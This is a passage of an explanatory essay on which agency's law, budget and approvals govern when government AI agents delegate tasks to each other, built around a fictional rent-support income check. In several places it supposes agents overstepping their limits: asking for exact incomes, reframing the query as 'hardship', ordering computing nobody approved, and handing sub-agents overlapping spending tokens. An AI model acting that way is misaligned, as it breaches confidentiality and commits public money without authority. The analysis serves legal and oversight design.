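# Whose authority governs when government AI agents delegate tasks to one another

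## What happens when one agency's AI agent asks another's for help

Government agencies have begun to use AI agents, software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out tasks by calling tools, databases or other agents. Most now serve a single agency. But much government work depends on something another agency holds, such as a tax record or a budget, and agencies may soon let their agents ask one another for it directly.

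Every agency has a mandate, the tasks and powers that the law gives it. An AI agent has no mandate of its own and works under that of the agency that runs it, on a task that an official started. When it asks another agency's AI agent for help, the second agency's mandate also applies, and different officials are responsible. Someone then has to decide which mandate governs and how the receiving agency can check what the request permits. Administrative law and computer security each provide part of the answer.

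### A rent-support check across three agencies

The Housing Agency of a fictional country pays rent support to tenants on low incomes. To qualify, an applicant must have had an income below $40,000 in 2025. A caseworker asks the agency's AI agent to check 1,200 named applicants. The Housing Agency holds no income records, so its agent asks the Tax Agency's AI agent to answer yes or no, within 24 hours, whether each applicant's 2025 income was below the limit.

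The limit of one answer each keeps the Housing Agency from working out a person's income. If its agent could repeat the question with other thresholds, each new answer would halve the range in which the income could lie. Ten more yes-or-no answers would narrow an income between zero and $40,000 to a band of about $40, giving the agency something close to the tax record itself.

The Tax Agency does not have enough spare computing that day to match 1,200 applicants to their tax files in time, so its agent asks the Computing Agency's AI agent for up to $5,000 of computing. The Tax Agency is the providing agency in the Housing Agency's request and the requesting agency in this second request, where the Computing Agency is the providing agency.

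Four officials have a part in this, and their powers differ.

| Official | Agency | What the official may do |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Housing Agency | Start the check and read the applicants' files |
| Requesting official | Housing Agency | Ask other agencies for personal data |
| Releasing official | Tax Agency | Approve what the Tax Agency hands over |
| Funds official | Tax Agency | Commit the Tax Agency's money |

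If the request had been made on paper, the caseworker would have drafted a letter, the requesting official would have signed it, and the releasing official would have read it before anybody opened a tax file. AI agents could complete the whole sequence in minutes, and the caseworker might be the only one of these people who knew about it.

### Identity, permission and proof

Government computers exchanged data long before AI agents existed. Estonia's X-tee data exchange layer, for example, links the information systems of different organisations. On a conventional link of this kind, officials and engineers agree in advance which query may run, and the software repeats it. An AI agent plans its own steps and so composes its own requests. If exact incomes would suit its plan better than a yes or a no, the Housing Agency's agent might request those instead. The providing agency therefore has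 to check each request as it comes in.

That check includes both authentication, which establishes who is asking, and authorization, which establishes what the asker may do. The Tax Agency can be certain that a message came from the Housing Agency and still have no right to answer it. People easily confuse the two because a familiar sender tends to look like a permitted one.

Engineers commonly use digital signatures for authentication. The signer holds a secret number, the private key, and gives out a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the private key and the message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the key and that exact message; if somebody adds one name to the list of 1,200, the check fails. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the signer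 had the legal power to make the request. If the AI agent holds the key, the signature also doesn't show that an official read the request.

Authorization is often carried in a token, a digitally protected message that states what its holder may do. A token for the income check could list the 1,200 people, the one permitted question, the limit of one answer per person and an expiry time 24 hours away. These limits are the scope of the request. The Tax Agency's software can check each query against the scope and refuse any that fall outside it, without using AI.

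Scope has to cover actions and approvals as well as data. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, the Estonian Information System Authority's outline of a project on AI agents in public services, separates access to information from taking action, and both from approvals and signatures. Permission to read a record does not include permission to change or submit anything, and even when an agent may carry out a task, a person may still have to confirm or sign. In the rent-support check, the income question requires access and the $5,000 order is an action. Either may also need an official's approval.

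Delegation means passing on a task together with the authority needed for it. Here, the caseworker delegates to the Housing Agency's agent, which delegates to the Tax Agency's agent, which delegates to the Computing Agency's agent. This sequence is the delegation chain. It is weakest at the far end, where the Computing Agency's agent receives an order from the Tax Agency that does not, by itself, show any connection to a caseworker two agencies away. Unless the request includes evidence of the earlier steps, the Computing Agency cannot tell whether the $5,000 is for rent support or for something no official requested.

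Keys and tokens also work only within a trust domain, the set of systems that accept one organisation's identities and keys. The Housing Agency's servers accept tokens signed by the agency's own identity service. The Tax Agency's servers won't accept those tokens until somebody at the Tax Agency decides to accept Housing Agency keys and chooses which requests they can be used for. AI agents have no shared identity system that would make this decision easier. In the United States, the standards agency NIST (2026) was still inviting comments this spring on a concept paper about agent identity and authorization. Estonia's draft register of agents would at first admit only private individuals, with one agent each, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026).

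### Whose law, whose money, whose approval, what proof

Passing every technical check doesn't make a request lawful, and lawful requests can arrive without any supporting evidence. The rent-support check therefore raises four questions that must be answered separately.

The Housing Agency's mandate lets it decide who gets rent support, and presumably lets it ask for the facts it needs. Whether the Tax Agency may answer depends on its own legal obligations, which in most countries include a duty to keep tax records confidential. The legal rules connecting one agency's power to request information with another's power to disclose it vary from country to country.

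Authority to spend money has to be traced separately. The caseworker approved no spending, and the Housing Agency's request mentioned none. The Tax Agency's agent places the $5,000 order in the Tax Agency's name, which suggests that the Tax Agency's funds official must approve it. But the work is for rent support, so if the Tax Agency pays, its budget subsidises another agency's programme. If the Housing Agency is to pay, someone there with authority over its budget should have agreed before the order was placed.

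The caseworker's instruction started the process, but the caseworker had no power to request tax data or release it. The requesting official may have approved this kind of request in general terms months ago, without seeing the list of 1,200, and the releasing official may have approved this kind of answer in the same way. Whether these standing approvals are enough or a person must review each batch is a legal question, regardless of how fast the software works.

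The Tax Agency also needs evidence that the requesting official approved the request. A token that the official signed with their own key provides this, and the agency can check it without phoning anyone. A line in the request that reads "approved by the requesting official" is only a claim, because any software could have written it.

The answers can easily differ. Suppose the law allows the disclosure, the releasing official has approved it and the signatures are in order, but the funds official has not agreed to the $5,000. The Tax Agency is then allowed to answer the question but not to buy the computing. Its agent would have to work through the names on the agency's own machines and miss the 24-hour limit, or stop and ask. An agent that treated the releasing official's approval as permission for the whole job would spend money nobody had authorised.

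### How far deployment has come

The rent-support check is still hypothetical. Searches of public sources, mainly about the United States, Estonia and the United Arab Emirates, found no working case in which one agency's AI agent passes a task to another agency's agent, which then carries it out under the second agency's powers. One may exist in a country that gets less coverage, or on a network that its owners do not discuss publicly.

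Agencies have a growing number of AI agents that work within a single agency. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, uses one to answer travellers. It handles 100,000 conversations a month, according to *TSA uses AI agent to respond to 100,000 traveler conversations per month* (Robles, 2026). Salesforce, which supplies AI agents to government, says 96% of the inquiries are resolved without escalation to a human. The Department of Labor plans an agent for its contact centre that will record callers' details, open formal cases and transfer a case to a worker if the caller wants one, according to FedTech's *How Agentic AI in Government Can Transform Federal Operations* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs has signed a three-year, $1.6 billion licence for agents. Google is introducing agents across the Pentagon's workforce of three million,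 starting on unclassified networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026).

It is harder to establish how common such agents are. FedTech repeats a finding that 82% of government organisations have deployed AI agents, but the research was done for Salesforce, and the figure depends heavily on how "agent" and "deployment" are defined. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) used interviews and the government's own inventories, and found that federal use of AI of all kinds had sped up but remained concentrated in a handful of large agencies.

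The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious stated aim, which is for AI agents to manage operations and execute decisions across the federal government without human intervention. The Government of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* describes the retreat where the government launched a first group of four agents. They cover procurement, tax auditing, customer happiness and technical support, and in June 2026 the government announced 90-day sprints in which 50 federal entities are to develop agents, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project*. Entities building agents at the same time will probably soon want one another's data.

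In the United States, the nearest thing to a link between two agencies' AI systems is still only planned. In October 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel office, released a test version of a chatbot that answers questions about the federal workforce. FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026) explains that the chatbot turns each question into a database query, runs it on the office's data and shows the user the query. The office intends to integrate it with America.gov, the chatbot that the Trump administration launched on September 29 as an entry point to federal services. Because the workforce data are already public, no official has to approve the release of an answer about average salaries by state. A working link would therefore show that one system can pass a question to the other, but it would not test any question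 of authority.

FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026) describes the site as mainly a switchboard that answers questions and links people to the right federal website. Its next phase adds Login.gov, the government's sign-on service, so that people can prove who they are and complete some processes on the platform, such as passport applications. Mary Bati, the senior IT official at the design studio behind the site, stressed in an interview that neither the studio nor the White House owns the functions people will reach through it. The State Department will still decide who gets a passport. This clearly answers the question of mandate, but the case involves a citizen using a website, and no agent yet makes a request in an agency's name.

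In January 2026 another US body, the Government Publishing Office, launched a public server that lets outside AI agents query the official repository of federal documents, as the Inter-American Development Bank notes in *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026). The server uses the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and data sources. Here too the material is public, and any agent may query it.

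Estonia comes closest to the rent-support check. Its Bürokratt is a network of chatbots on public bodies' websites that directs users to the right source, so they need not know which body is responsible. *Burokratt* (2025), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, lists it in 22 public-sector service environments as of March 2026. Apolitical's *Bürokratt* describes a planned central classifier, a program that sorts questions by subject, through which the separate assistants would pass queries to one another securely. Each institution or policy area is then to run its own agent in a cooperating network, with agents that can file an application or make a booking for a person. GovInsider's *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt, its 'Siri of public services'* said work on the personalised agents would start in 2026.

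The Inter-American Development Bank treats Bürokratt as an early example of government by AI agents. That is a fair description of its technical infrastructure, but the network currently routes questions from citizens themselves. The Housing Agency's agent, by contrast, asks on its agency's behalf about 1,200 people who take no part in the exchange, and its request triggers spending at a third agency. The bank judges that most governments still lack the institutional, legal and technical capacity to manage the risks of agents at scale.

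Estonia has also begun work on the checks. The Estonian Information System Authority is running a pilot called Reason Reserve from May 2026 to April 2028 on a budget of €1 million. It plans to test permission checks and records of agents' actions in one complete service process, which will also show where a human has to step in. The agents in the pilot act for people and businesses that deal with the state. Even if it succeeds, the pilot would show how an agency can verify those agents, but requests from one agency's agent to another's would still need to be tested.

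## Which agency's law governs the request

The clearest written answer is in German law, which calls the help that one public authority gives another on request official assistance (*Amtshilfe*). Under section 7 of the federal *Administrative Procedure Act* (2004), the requesting authority's law determines whether the measure that the help serves is lawful, and the assisting authority follows its own law in providing the help. The requesting authority is responsible to the assisting authority for the legality of the measure, and the assisting authority is responsible for how it carries out the assistance.

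Germany's states have their own procedure acts. *Administrative Procedure Act*, an overview from the federal interior ministry (BMI), describes them as largely the same as the federal act. *Art. 7 Durchführung der Amtshilfe*, on the Bavarian law portal Gesetze Bayern, divides the laws and responsibilities as the federal act does.

In the rent-support check, the measure is the Housing Agency's income test. Housing law determines whether the agency may apply that test and verify the result with another authority. Tax law governs who may open a tax file and what the Tax Agency may disclose from it. If housing law sets the income limit for a year other than 2025, the Housing Agency is responsible for the error, even though the Tax Agency did the matching. The Tax Agency is responsible if its agent confuses two people of the same name or returns exact incomes.

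In this scheme, the Tax Agency opens its files under its own statute. The request gives it a reason to do so but transfers no power between the agencies. Under German law, what engineers call delegation from one AI agent to another is therefore usually a request for help.

### Grounds for asking and grounds for refusing

Under section 5, an authority may ask another for help when the law prevents it from performing the act itself, when it lacks the staff or equipment, when it needs facts it cannot find out itself, when it needs documents or other evidence the other authority holds, or when doing the work itself would cost much more. The list is open-ended, so other good reasons may count. The Housing Agency would rely on its need for facts. A tax official could reply that the agency can get those facts by asking each applicant for a tax statement, and the agency would then point to the cost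 of handling 1,200 statements.

Section 5 also determines how the authority that receives the request may respond. The current Bavarian version, Gesetze Bayern's *Art. 5 Voraussetzungen und Grenzen der Amtshilfe*, allows the same responses.

| The authority that receives the request | Circumstances |
|---|---|
| Must refuse | The law prevents it from helping, or the help would seriously harm the federation or a state |
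| Need not hand over files or information | A law, or the nature of the matter, requires secrecy |
| May refuse | Another authority could help much more easily or cheaply, the expense would be disproportionate, or helping would seriously endanger its own work |
| May not refuse | It merely considers the request or its aim unwise |

Because of tax confidentiality, the income question normally falls under one of the first two rows. The general duty to assist does not lift that confidentiality, so the Tax Agency may answer only if a provision of tax or data-protection law allows it to.

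The last row limits how the Tax Agency may configure its AI agent. The agency can set it to reject requests that tax law does not allow, but not lawful requests that the agency thinks are bad housing policy. Software would struggle to apply the third row, because a server can check an expiry time but not whether something is "disproportionate". If the two authorities still disagree, a supervisory authority decides, but it is unlikely to do so within the 24 hours the caseworker's request allows.

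Gesetze Bayern's *Art. 4 Amtshilfepflicht* does not count help as official assistance if it is given within a chain of command or is already the assisting authority's own task. If the Computing Agency exists to run machines for other agencies, the $5,000 order is therefore ordinary business under that agency's own statute. If it is, say, a weather service with idle computers, the order is a request for official assistance on the ground that the Tax Agency lacks equipment. Section 8 then rules out an administrative fee but lets the weather service reclaim its larger expenses, unless both agencies belong to the same legal entity.

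The Bavarian text also describes official assistance as supplementary help. German lawyers generally take this to mean help in individual cases, so a standing link that handles thousands of queries every night would need its own legal basis. This is probably the most important limit in the German rule for AI agents, since agencies would build such links mainly for routine traffic.

A real German rent-support check would start from the assistance rules in the Fiscal Code or the Social Code, because Section 2 of the general Act excludes tax and welfare procedures under those codes. Their rules differ only slightly from the Act's. Section 112 of the Fiscal Code (in English in LawEuro's *5th Subchapter. Legal and administrative assistance*) lets a revenue authority ask for help when it lacks staff or equipment, as the Tax Agency does here.

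### Relying on another agency in United States law

The US Administrative Procedure Act has no chapter on official assistance. American courts have instead addressed the problem by asking when an agency has given away a decision that Congress told it to make. Lawyers call this subdelegation, because the agency passes on a power that Congress had delegated to it.

The leading case concerned telephone networks. A 1996 statute told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which parts of their networks established local phone companies had to share with new competitors. The FCC had to consider whether lack of access would "impair" a competitor's service. Costs varied between local markets, so the FCC made a provisional national finding about switches, the equipment that routes calls, and let state regulators make exceptions. The FCC argued that an agency may pass on its powers unless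 Congress forbids it, and that Congress had not.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected this argument in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). It held that an agency may presumptively delegate decisions to its own subordinates, but needs affirmative evidence that Congress allowed it to delegate them to an outside body, whether private or governmental. The agency clearly remains responsible for what its subordinates decide, but if an outsider decides, the public may not know whom to hold accountable, and the outsider may pursue its own aims.

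The judges accepted that an agency may still get help from outside. It may require another body's consent before giving its own, as when the managers of a federal seashore issued vehicle permits only to drivers who already held one from the neighbouring town. It may have others gather facts, and it may take advice if it makes the final decision itself. The FCC had gone further by letting state regulators define the markets and apply the legal standard to them. A company that objected could appeal to the FCC, but had no assurance that the FCC would ever respond.

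Later courts disagreed about what this means when the outside body is another federal department. Under the H-2B visa programme, employers may bring in foreign workers for temporary non-farm jobs if they cannot find unemployed people in the United States to do the work. Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to decide each petition after consulting "appropriate agencies". Homeland Security chose to consult the Department of Labor by requiring employers to obtain a labour certificate from that department. For years, Homeland Security could still admit workers whose employer did not get a certificate. Under rules the two departments issued in December 2008, an employer without one could no longer petition Homeland Security at all.

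The Third Circuit (2014) found the arrangement lawful when it heard a challenge to one of the Labor Department's wage rules. It considered the certificate a reasonable condition because the Labor Department knew more about the labour market and Homeland Security still had to check everything else, such as whether the worker meant to go home afterwards. In a footnote that LexisNexis (2014) reproduced, the judges called the decision difficult and acknowledged a possible conflict with another appeals court.

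A landscaping company and a snow-removal company from Colorado then won on the same point in the Tenth Circuit's *G.H. Daniels III & Associates, Inc. v. Perez* (2015). The judges pointed out that the Third Circuit's reasoning holds only when the Labor Department grants the certificate, because a refusal leaves Homeland Security with nothing to decide. They added that the recipient of advice must be able to ignore it. The order is unpublished and does not bind later courts. The judges also declined to consider a statute that may have authorised the delegation, because the government had raised it too late. Still, the Tenth Circuit has the better argument on refusals.

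Both courts applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so a court considering the question now would have to decide for itself what "consultation" means. It would probably give more weight to the Tenth Circuit's dictionary definitions than to Homeland Security's preference.

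An alcohol-labelling case shows one agency lawfully relying on another. A vodka maker wanted to advertise that an additive protected drinkers' DNA from alcohol, and sent 112 scientific articles or studies to the Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau. The bureau asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to analyse them. The FDA recommended no outcome. The bureau went through the FDA's analysis study by study, explained why it agreed, and refused the claims in a 47-page letter. In *Bellion Spirits, LLC v. United States of America* (2021), the D.C. Circuit found no improper delegation and noted that Congress had expressly allowed the use of other agencies' services. The bureau's detailed reasoning helped persuade the judges, but such reasoning may be weaker evidence of an agency's own judgment in future, because an AI agent can write 47 pages of reasons for a conclusion that nobody at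 the agency has considered.

The Housing Agency's use of the Tax Agency's answers looks like fact gathering if the Housing Agency has defined income and the Tax Agency only compares a figure with $40,000. If the request leaves the Tax Agency's agent to decide whether a redundancy payment counts as income, the agent is applying the Housing Agency's eligibility rule, much as the state regulators applied the FCC's. If a "no" automatically ends an application, and the tenant has no chance to show that the tax file is wrong, the Tax Agency has made the final decision on that tenant, as the Labor Department did on the Colorado companies.

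The Tax Agency has the authority to decide whether to release tax information. If its agent answers every request that carries a valid Housing Agency signature, the Housing Agency in effect decides what tax information is released. The Tax Agency may require the requesting official's approval before releasing information, but it also needs its own rules and must be able to refuse in practice.

Matthew Stephenson of Harvard Law School, who clerked for the judge who wrote the FCC opinion, set out the opinion's weaknesses in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* (2021). It is unclear exactly when heavy reliance on outside facts becomes a handover, or how a court should recognise a rubber stamp. The opinion also gives no weight to expertise, although the state regulators may well have known their local markets better than the FCC did. Stephenson defends the opinion by arguing that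 some loss of accuracy may be worth accepting to stop agencies from outsourcing hard choices.

He also points to *Batterton v. Francis* (1977), which fits the framework badly. In that case, the Supreme Court allowed a federal department to let states decide whether certain fathers counted as unemployed for a benefit programme. The statute referred to unemployment "determined in accordance with standards prescribed by the Secretary", which left more room for outside decisions than an instruction that the Secretary determine it. Small differences in wording could matter just as much for AI agents. A law under which the Tax Agency "shall determine" each release leaves less room for automatic answers than one under which releases follow standards that the Tax Agency sets.

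### Britain's Carltona principle and the European Union's Meroni doctrine

British courts reach a similar position on subordinates by a different theory. During the Second World War, the Commissioners of Works requisitioned a food factory. A civil servant signed the notice, and the owners objected that the responsible minister had never considered their case. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal upheld the requisition. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform in person, so a responsible official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own, and the minister answers for it to Parliament. On this view, the minister has not delegated the decision to the official.

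That theory applies only within a department. In *R (Bourgass) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat a prison governor's decision to keep prisoners in segregation as the minister's, because governors hold a separate office with powers of their own. The releasing official can therefore act for the head of the Tax Agency if the agency is an ordinary ministerial department, but the Housing Agency's requesting official cannot, regardless of what is written in a token.

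The closest case to a dispute between two agencies is a planning case, *H Lavender & Son Ltd v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970). A company wanted to dig gravel on farmland, and the housing minister refused permission under a policy of allowing digging on such land only if the agriculture minister did not object. The High Court quashed the refusal because the housing minister could consider his colleague's objection but had treated it as decisive. In 2015, the Tenth Circuit objected to the H-2B rules on much the same ground.

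The European Union's rule on delegating powers comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, had delegated the running of a scrap-metal subsidy scheme to two bodies set up under Belgian private law. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a demand for payment, and the Court of Justice annulled the decision behind it. The court ruled that an institution cannot delegate wider powers than it holds, and that the conditions on its own use of those powers, such as a duty to give reasons, also bind the body that receives them. An institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can strictly review, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy.

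The court has since applied the doctrine less strictly. In *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), it let the EU's securities regulator keep an emergency power to ban short selling, a way of betting on falling prices, because the legislation set precise conditions and courts could review each ban. *Meroni* concerns the EU's own institutions and would not directly govern two national agencies, but its test suits AI agents well because software can check a clearly defined executive power. The question "Was this person's 2025 income below $40,000?" easily meets that test. *Meroni* also bars a body from delegating wider powers than it has. By the same rule, the Housing Agency, which has no right to browse tax files, could not give that right to its own agent or anyone else's.

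### Whether software can hold delegated power

All these rules assume that somebody at each agency makes a decision. When two AI agents handle a request between themselves, it is unclear whether anyone has made one.

The most useful case on this question involves software far simpler than an AI agent. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest, and applied to have the interest cancelled. An officer with the legal power to cancel it entered some details into a template for bulk letters and did not read the result. According to the letter, the tax office had agreed to accept A$839,115.43, including interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then told him he still owed most of the interest.

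In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges found for the tax office. They agreed that the letter, on its natural reading, settled the whole debt. But they held that a decision to cancel interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked authority over so large a sum, so no decision to cancel it had been made. The majority took this test from an earlier migration case, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) recounts. In that case, a tribunal member had plainly made up his mind, and the dispute was about when his decision became final.

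Justice Kerr, in dissent, thought the test was becoming outdated. Departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions, and in commerce "machines make contracts with machines". He would have asked whether the office was following its normal practice and whether people outside the office would take the letter for a decision. Otherwise an agency could disown any letter by citing its officer's private thoughts, and people who had relied on it, such as Pintarich's bank, would bear the loss. The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted that, because human and automated work were becoming harder to separate.

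The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. The Tax Institute (2018) reported the refusal and commented that the debate over whether a decision existed was practically no help in running a modern tax system. A senior tax officer was also uncomfortable with the refusal to cancel the interest, and the officer's description of it became the title of the academic article *‘It is a bad look’*.

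The majority left open whether computers can ever decide. It described its test as a general statement that might not fit every issue, and the case involved a human officer with a half-finished task. Still, the reasoning creates a problem for the rent-support check. Suppose the Tax Agency's agent sends 1,200 answers and the releasing official has considered neither the batch nor the type of request. If tax law requires a decision before anyone discloses information, a court following *Pintarich* could find that nobody made one. The Housing Agency would then hold tax information that the Tax Agency had never validly released. A standing approval might count as the required decision if the official had actually considered this kind of request in advance.

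Some legislatures avoid the difficulty with deeming provisions, which treat a computer's output as the decision of a named official or agency. Kerr cited one example, section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, under the minister's control, and treats the results as the minister's own. In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make the Secretary of State's benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Germany has been more cautious. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automatic administrative acts only where a legal provision permits them and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement. The rule covers decisions with legal effect on people outside the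 administration, so it would apply to a letter refusing a tenant rent support, but probably not to the Tax Agency's internal "no".

Statutes that let officials leave decisions to software suggest that officials need this permission, since legislatures would otherwise have little reason to grant it. But legislatures also pass laws to remove doubt about existing powers, and an agency can argue that software is simply its instrument, like a typewriter. That argument is reasonable for a program that applies a fixed threshold, but much weaker for an AI agent that chooses which questions to ask and whom to ask, because no official chose those steps.

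Each provision attributes the software's result to an office or an agency. None gives public power to the software or new powers to the agency. A deeming provision for the Tax Agency would make its agent's answers the agency's own, but would not make an unlawful disclosure lawful. The drafters had rule-based programs in mind. An AI agent is a computer program in the ordinary sense, but an agency might struggle to prove that the agent was under the minister's control when it drew up a request nobody had foreseen.

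Reform has been slow. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging annual incomes from the tax office over fortnights, although entitlement depended on what people had earned in each fortnight. In 2023 a royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and the government's consultation on one closed in January 2025. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the data-protection limits on fully automated decisions, but it does not specify which official or agency holds the underlying power.

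### Where the systems agree and differ

A small change to the request would raise a similar problem in all these legal systems. Suppose the Housing Agency's agent asks the Tax Agency's agent which of the 1,200 applicants are "in financial hardship", and the Housing Agency pays everyone on the resulting list. In Germany, this would no longer count as supplementary help, because the Tax Agency would be doing the Housing Agency's central task. An American court would look for a statute allowing the Housing Agency to hand over the decision. A British judge would treat this like the gravel case, and under *Meroni* "hardship" would leave the Tax Agency too much discretion. An AI agent could easily make this change by itself, since it would finish its task faster by asking about hardship than by asking about income.

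The systems differ when the Tax Agency could lawfully answer the original question but does not want to. A German authority must help unless one of the listed grounds for refusal applies. American and British law impose no such general duty, so the Housing Agency would need a specific statute or an agreement with the Tax Agency. An AI agent that receives a refusal would therefore have to check whether it came from an official entitled to refuse. In Germany, it would also need to pass the dispute to a human who can take it to the supervisory authority.

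## Whose money pays for the work, and how spending limits are enforced

An agency can have the legal power to ask for help without having the money to pay for it. In the rent-support check, the Tax Agency's agent is about to order $5,000 of computing for work that serves the Housing Agency's programme. US law has detailed rules on which budget may pay for this, so suppose all three agencies belong to the US federal government.

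### How one agency buys from another

Congress provides money in appropriations, each for a stated purpose. Under section 1532 of the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, an agency may move money from one appropriation account to another only when a law authorises it. The Economy Act, section 1535 of the same title, gives agencies a general authority to buy goods and services from one another. The head of an agency may place an order on four conditions:

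- The ordering agency has the money available.
- Its head decides that the order is in the government's best interest.
- The other agency can supply the service or obtain it by contract.
- The agency head decides that a commercial firm could not supply it as conveniently or cheaply.

An AI agent could check the account balance and ask whether the Computing Agency has capacity. The other two conditions are decisions for the agency's head, who normally delegates them to other officials, though an agent could quickly collect the commercial prices that one of them requires for comparison. The requirement to compare prices had already caused concern by 2003, when Congress told the White House budget office to review whether the requirement hindered the Forest Service in obtaining military aircraft to fight wildfires.

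Under the Act, the seller determines the estimated or actual cost, and the two agencies later adjust any advance payment to match the actual cost. According to *Economy Act Agreements for Providing Goods or Services*, the seller must recover its full cost, including indirect costs, and may not make a profit. The Tax Agency's order should therefore state $5,000 as a ceiling. If it orders "the matching of 1,200 records" at cost without a ceiling and the job runs long, the Computing Agency could bill it $6,200.

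Limits on the buyer's money also apply to the order, so an agency cannot escape a restriction by having another agency do the buying. The order obligates, or legally commits, the buyer's appropriation. If the appropriation expires before the Computing Agency has done the work or contracted for it, the unused part of that commitment lapses. Some shared government services have their own statutes, whose rules replace the Economy Act's.

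The Tax Agency must also choose the right appropriation. Section 1301 of Title 31 restricts each appropriation to the purposes for which Congress made it. Under the accepted test, an expense must contribute reasonably to the appropriation's purpose, must not be prohibited by law, and must not be covered more specifically by another appropriation. The computing order may fail this test, because Congress gives the Tax Agency money to administer taxes, and matching tenants to tax files does little to serve that purpose. If the Housing Agency has money for verifying rent-support claims, the order should be paid for with that money.

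Otherwise the Tax Agency would in effect enlarge the Housing Agency's budget beyond what Congress approved. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress, and its *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006) calls this problem augmentation. The cleanest solution is for the Housing Agency to order the income check from the Tax Agency at full cost, and for the Tax Agency to place a separate order for the computing and recover the $5,000 as part of that cost.

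### Who signs and who is personally liable

The Economy Act mentions only agency heads, but the Treasury's standard order form has spaces for a programme official and a funding official from each agency. The buyer's funding official signs to obligate the money, and the seller's signs to start the work and bill for it. In the rent-support check, the Tax Agency's funding official would sign for the buyer. If the Computing Agency has to buy the capacity from a cloud company, procurement rules also require a written finding that the order meets the Act's conditions. A contracting officer, or another official the agency head designates, approves the finding.

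The Antideficiency Act forbids federal officers and employees to spend or commit more than an appropriation contains, or to commit money before Congress has provided it. Even an honest mistake can violate the Act. The agency must report any violation to the President and Congress, and the employee may face suspension without pay or dismissal. A knowing and wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, although prosecutions are practically unknown. Using the wrong appropriation can also lead to a violation if the right account is empty when the agency tries to correct the charge.

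An AI agent is neither an officer nor an employee, so if it commits $5,000 from an account that holds $3,000, investigators would presumably look for the person who let it place orders. That person could be the funds official, even if the official never saw the order.

As a separate safeguard, a certifying officer vouches for an ordinary bill before the government pays it. Section 3528 makes that officer responsible for the facts on the voucher, the arithmetic and the legality of the payment. The officer must personally repay any payment that the law prohibited or that was improper because the certificate was inaccurate.

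GAO's *What We Do* lists relief for such officers among the office's legal decisions. GAO may grant relief if the officer relied on official records and could not have found the error with reasonable diligence. It may also grant relief if the agency took on the obligation in good faith, no law specifically prohibited the payment and the government received value for it. The Justice Department has argued since 1991 that the Constitution does not allow GAO, as Congress's auditor, to relieve executive officials. It is also unclear whether an officer who trusts an AI agent's summary of an invoice has shown reasonable diligence.

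The $5,000 order would not get even this check, because under the Economy Act a bill from one agency to another needs no audit or certification before payment. The Tax Agency therefore has to control the spending when it places the order.

### When an AI agent's order binds the government

The Tax Agency's agent can request any number of quotes without committing money, because the commitment is made when it places an order. GAO lists Economy Act agreements among the obligations that need a binding agreement, and section 1501 requires written evidence of that agreement.

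Whether an AI agent's message can create such an agreement depends on what an official authorized beforehand. Only people with actual authority can bind the federal government, even if the other side reasonably believed someone else had it. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court ruled against farmers who had lost wheat that a local committee had wrongly told them was insurable. If the funds official has signed an order that lets the agent draw up to $5,000 of computing, the agent's requests within that limit come under the official's authority. If nobody has signed an order, an agent's message reading "we accept your price of $4,200" probably commits no money, and a Computing Agency that has already run the job has no valid order to bill against.

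Commercial law allows software a larger role. The E-SIGN Act of 2000 recognises contracts that an "electronic agent" helped to form, provided that the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. But an agency would still need to show which official's authority the AI agent was using.

Accepting a supplier's terms can be riskier than accepting its price. Online services often require customers to cover the provider's legal losses without limit. In 2012, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that a federal employee with contracting authority violates the Antideficiency Act by clicking "I agree" to such a clause, because the possible cost is unlimited. An employee without that authority does not, because the click does not bind the government. Procurement rules have since made these clauses unenforceable in federal contracts. Without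 such a rule, an AI agent with authority to accept terms could expose its agency to an unlimited cost while staying within a $5,000 price limit.

### Three tokens and one budget

Suppose the funds official has approved $5,000 and authorised the Tax Agency's agent to place orders up to that total. To meet the 24-hour limit, the agent starts three more AI agents, called sub-agents, and divides the 1,200 names among them. It gives each sub-agent a token with a $5,000 limit. Each token looks valid to the Computing Agency because none permits more than the agent's own authority.

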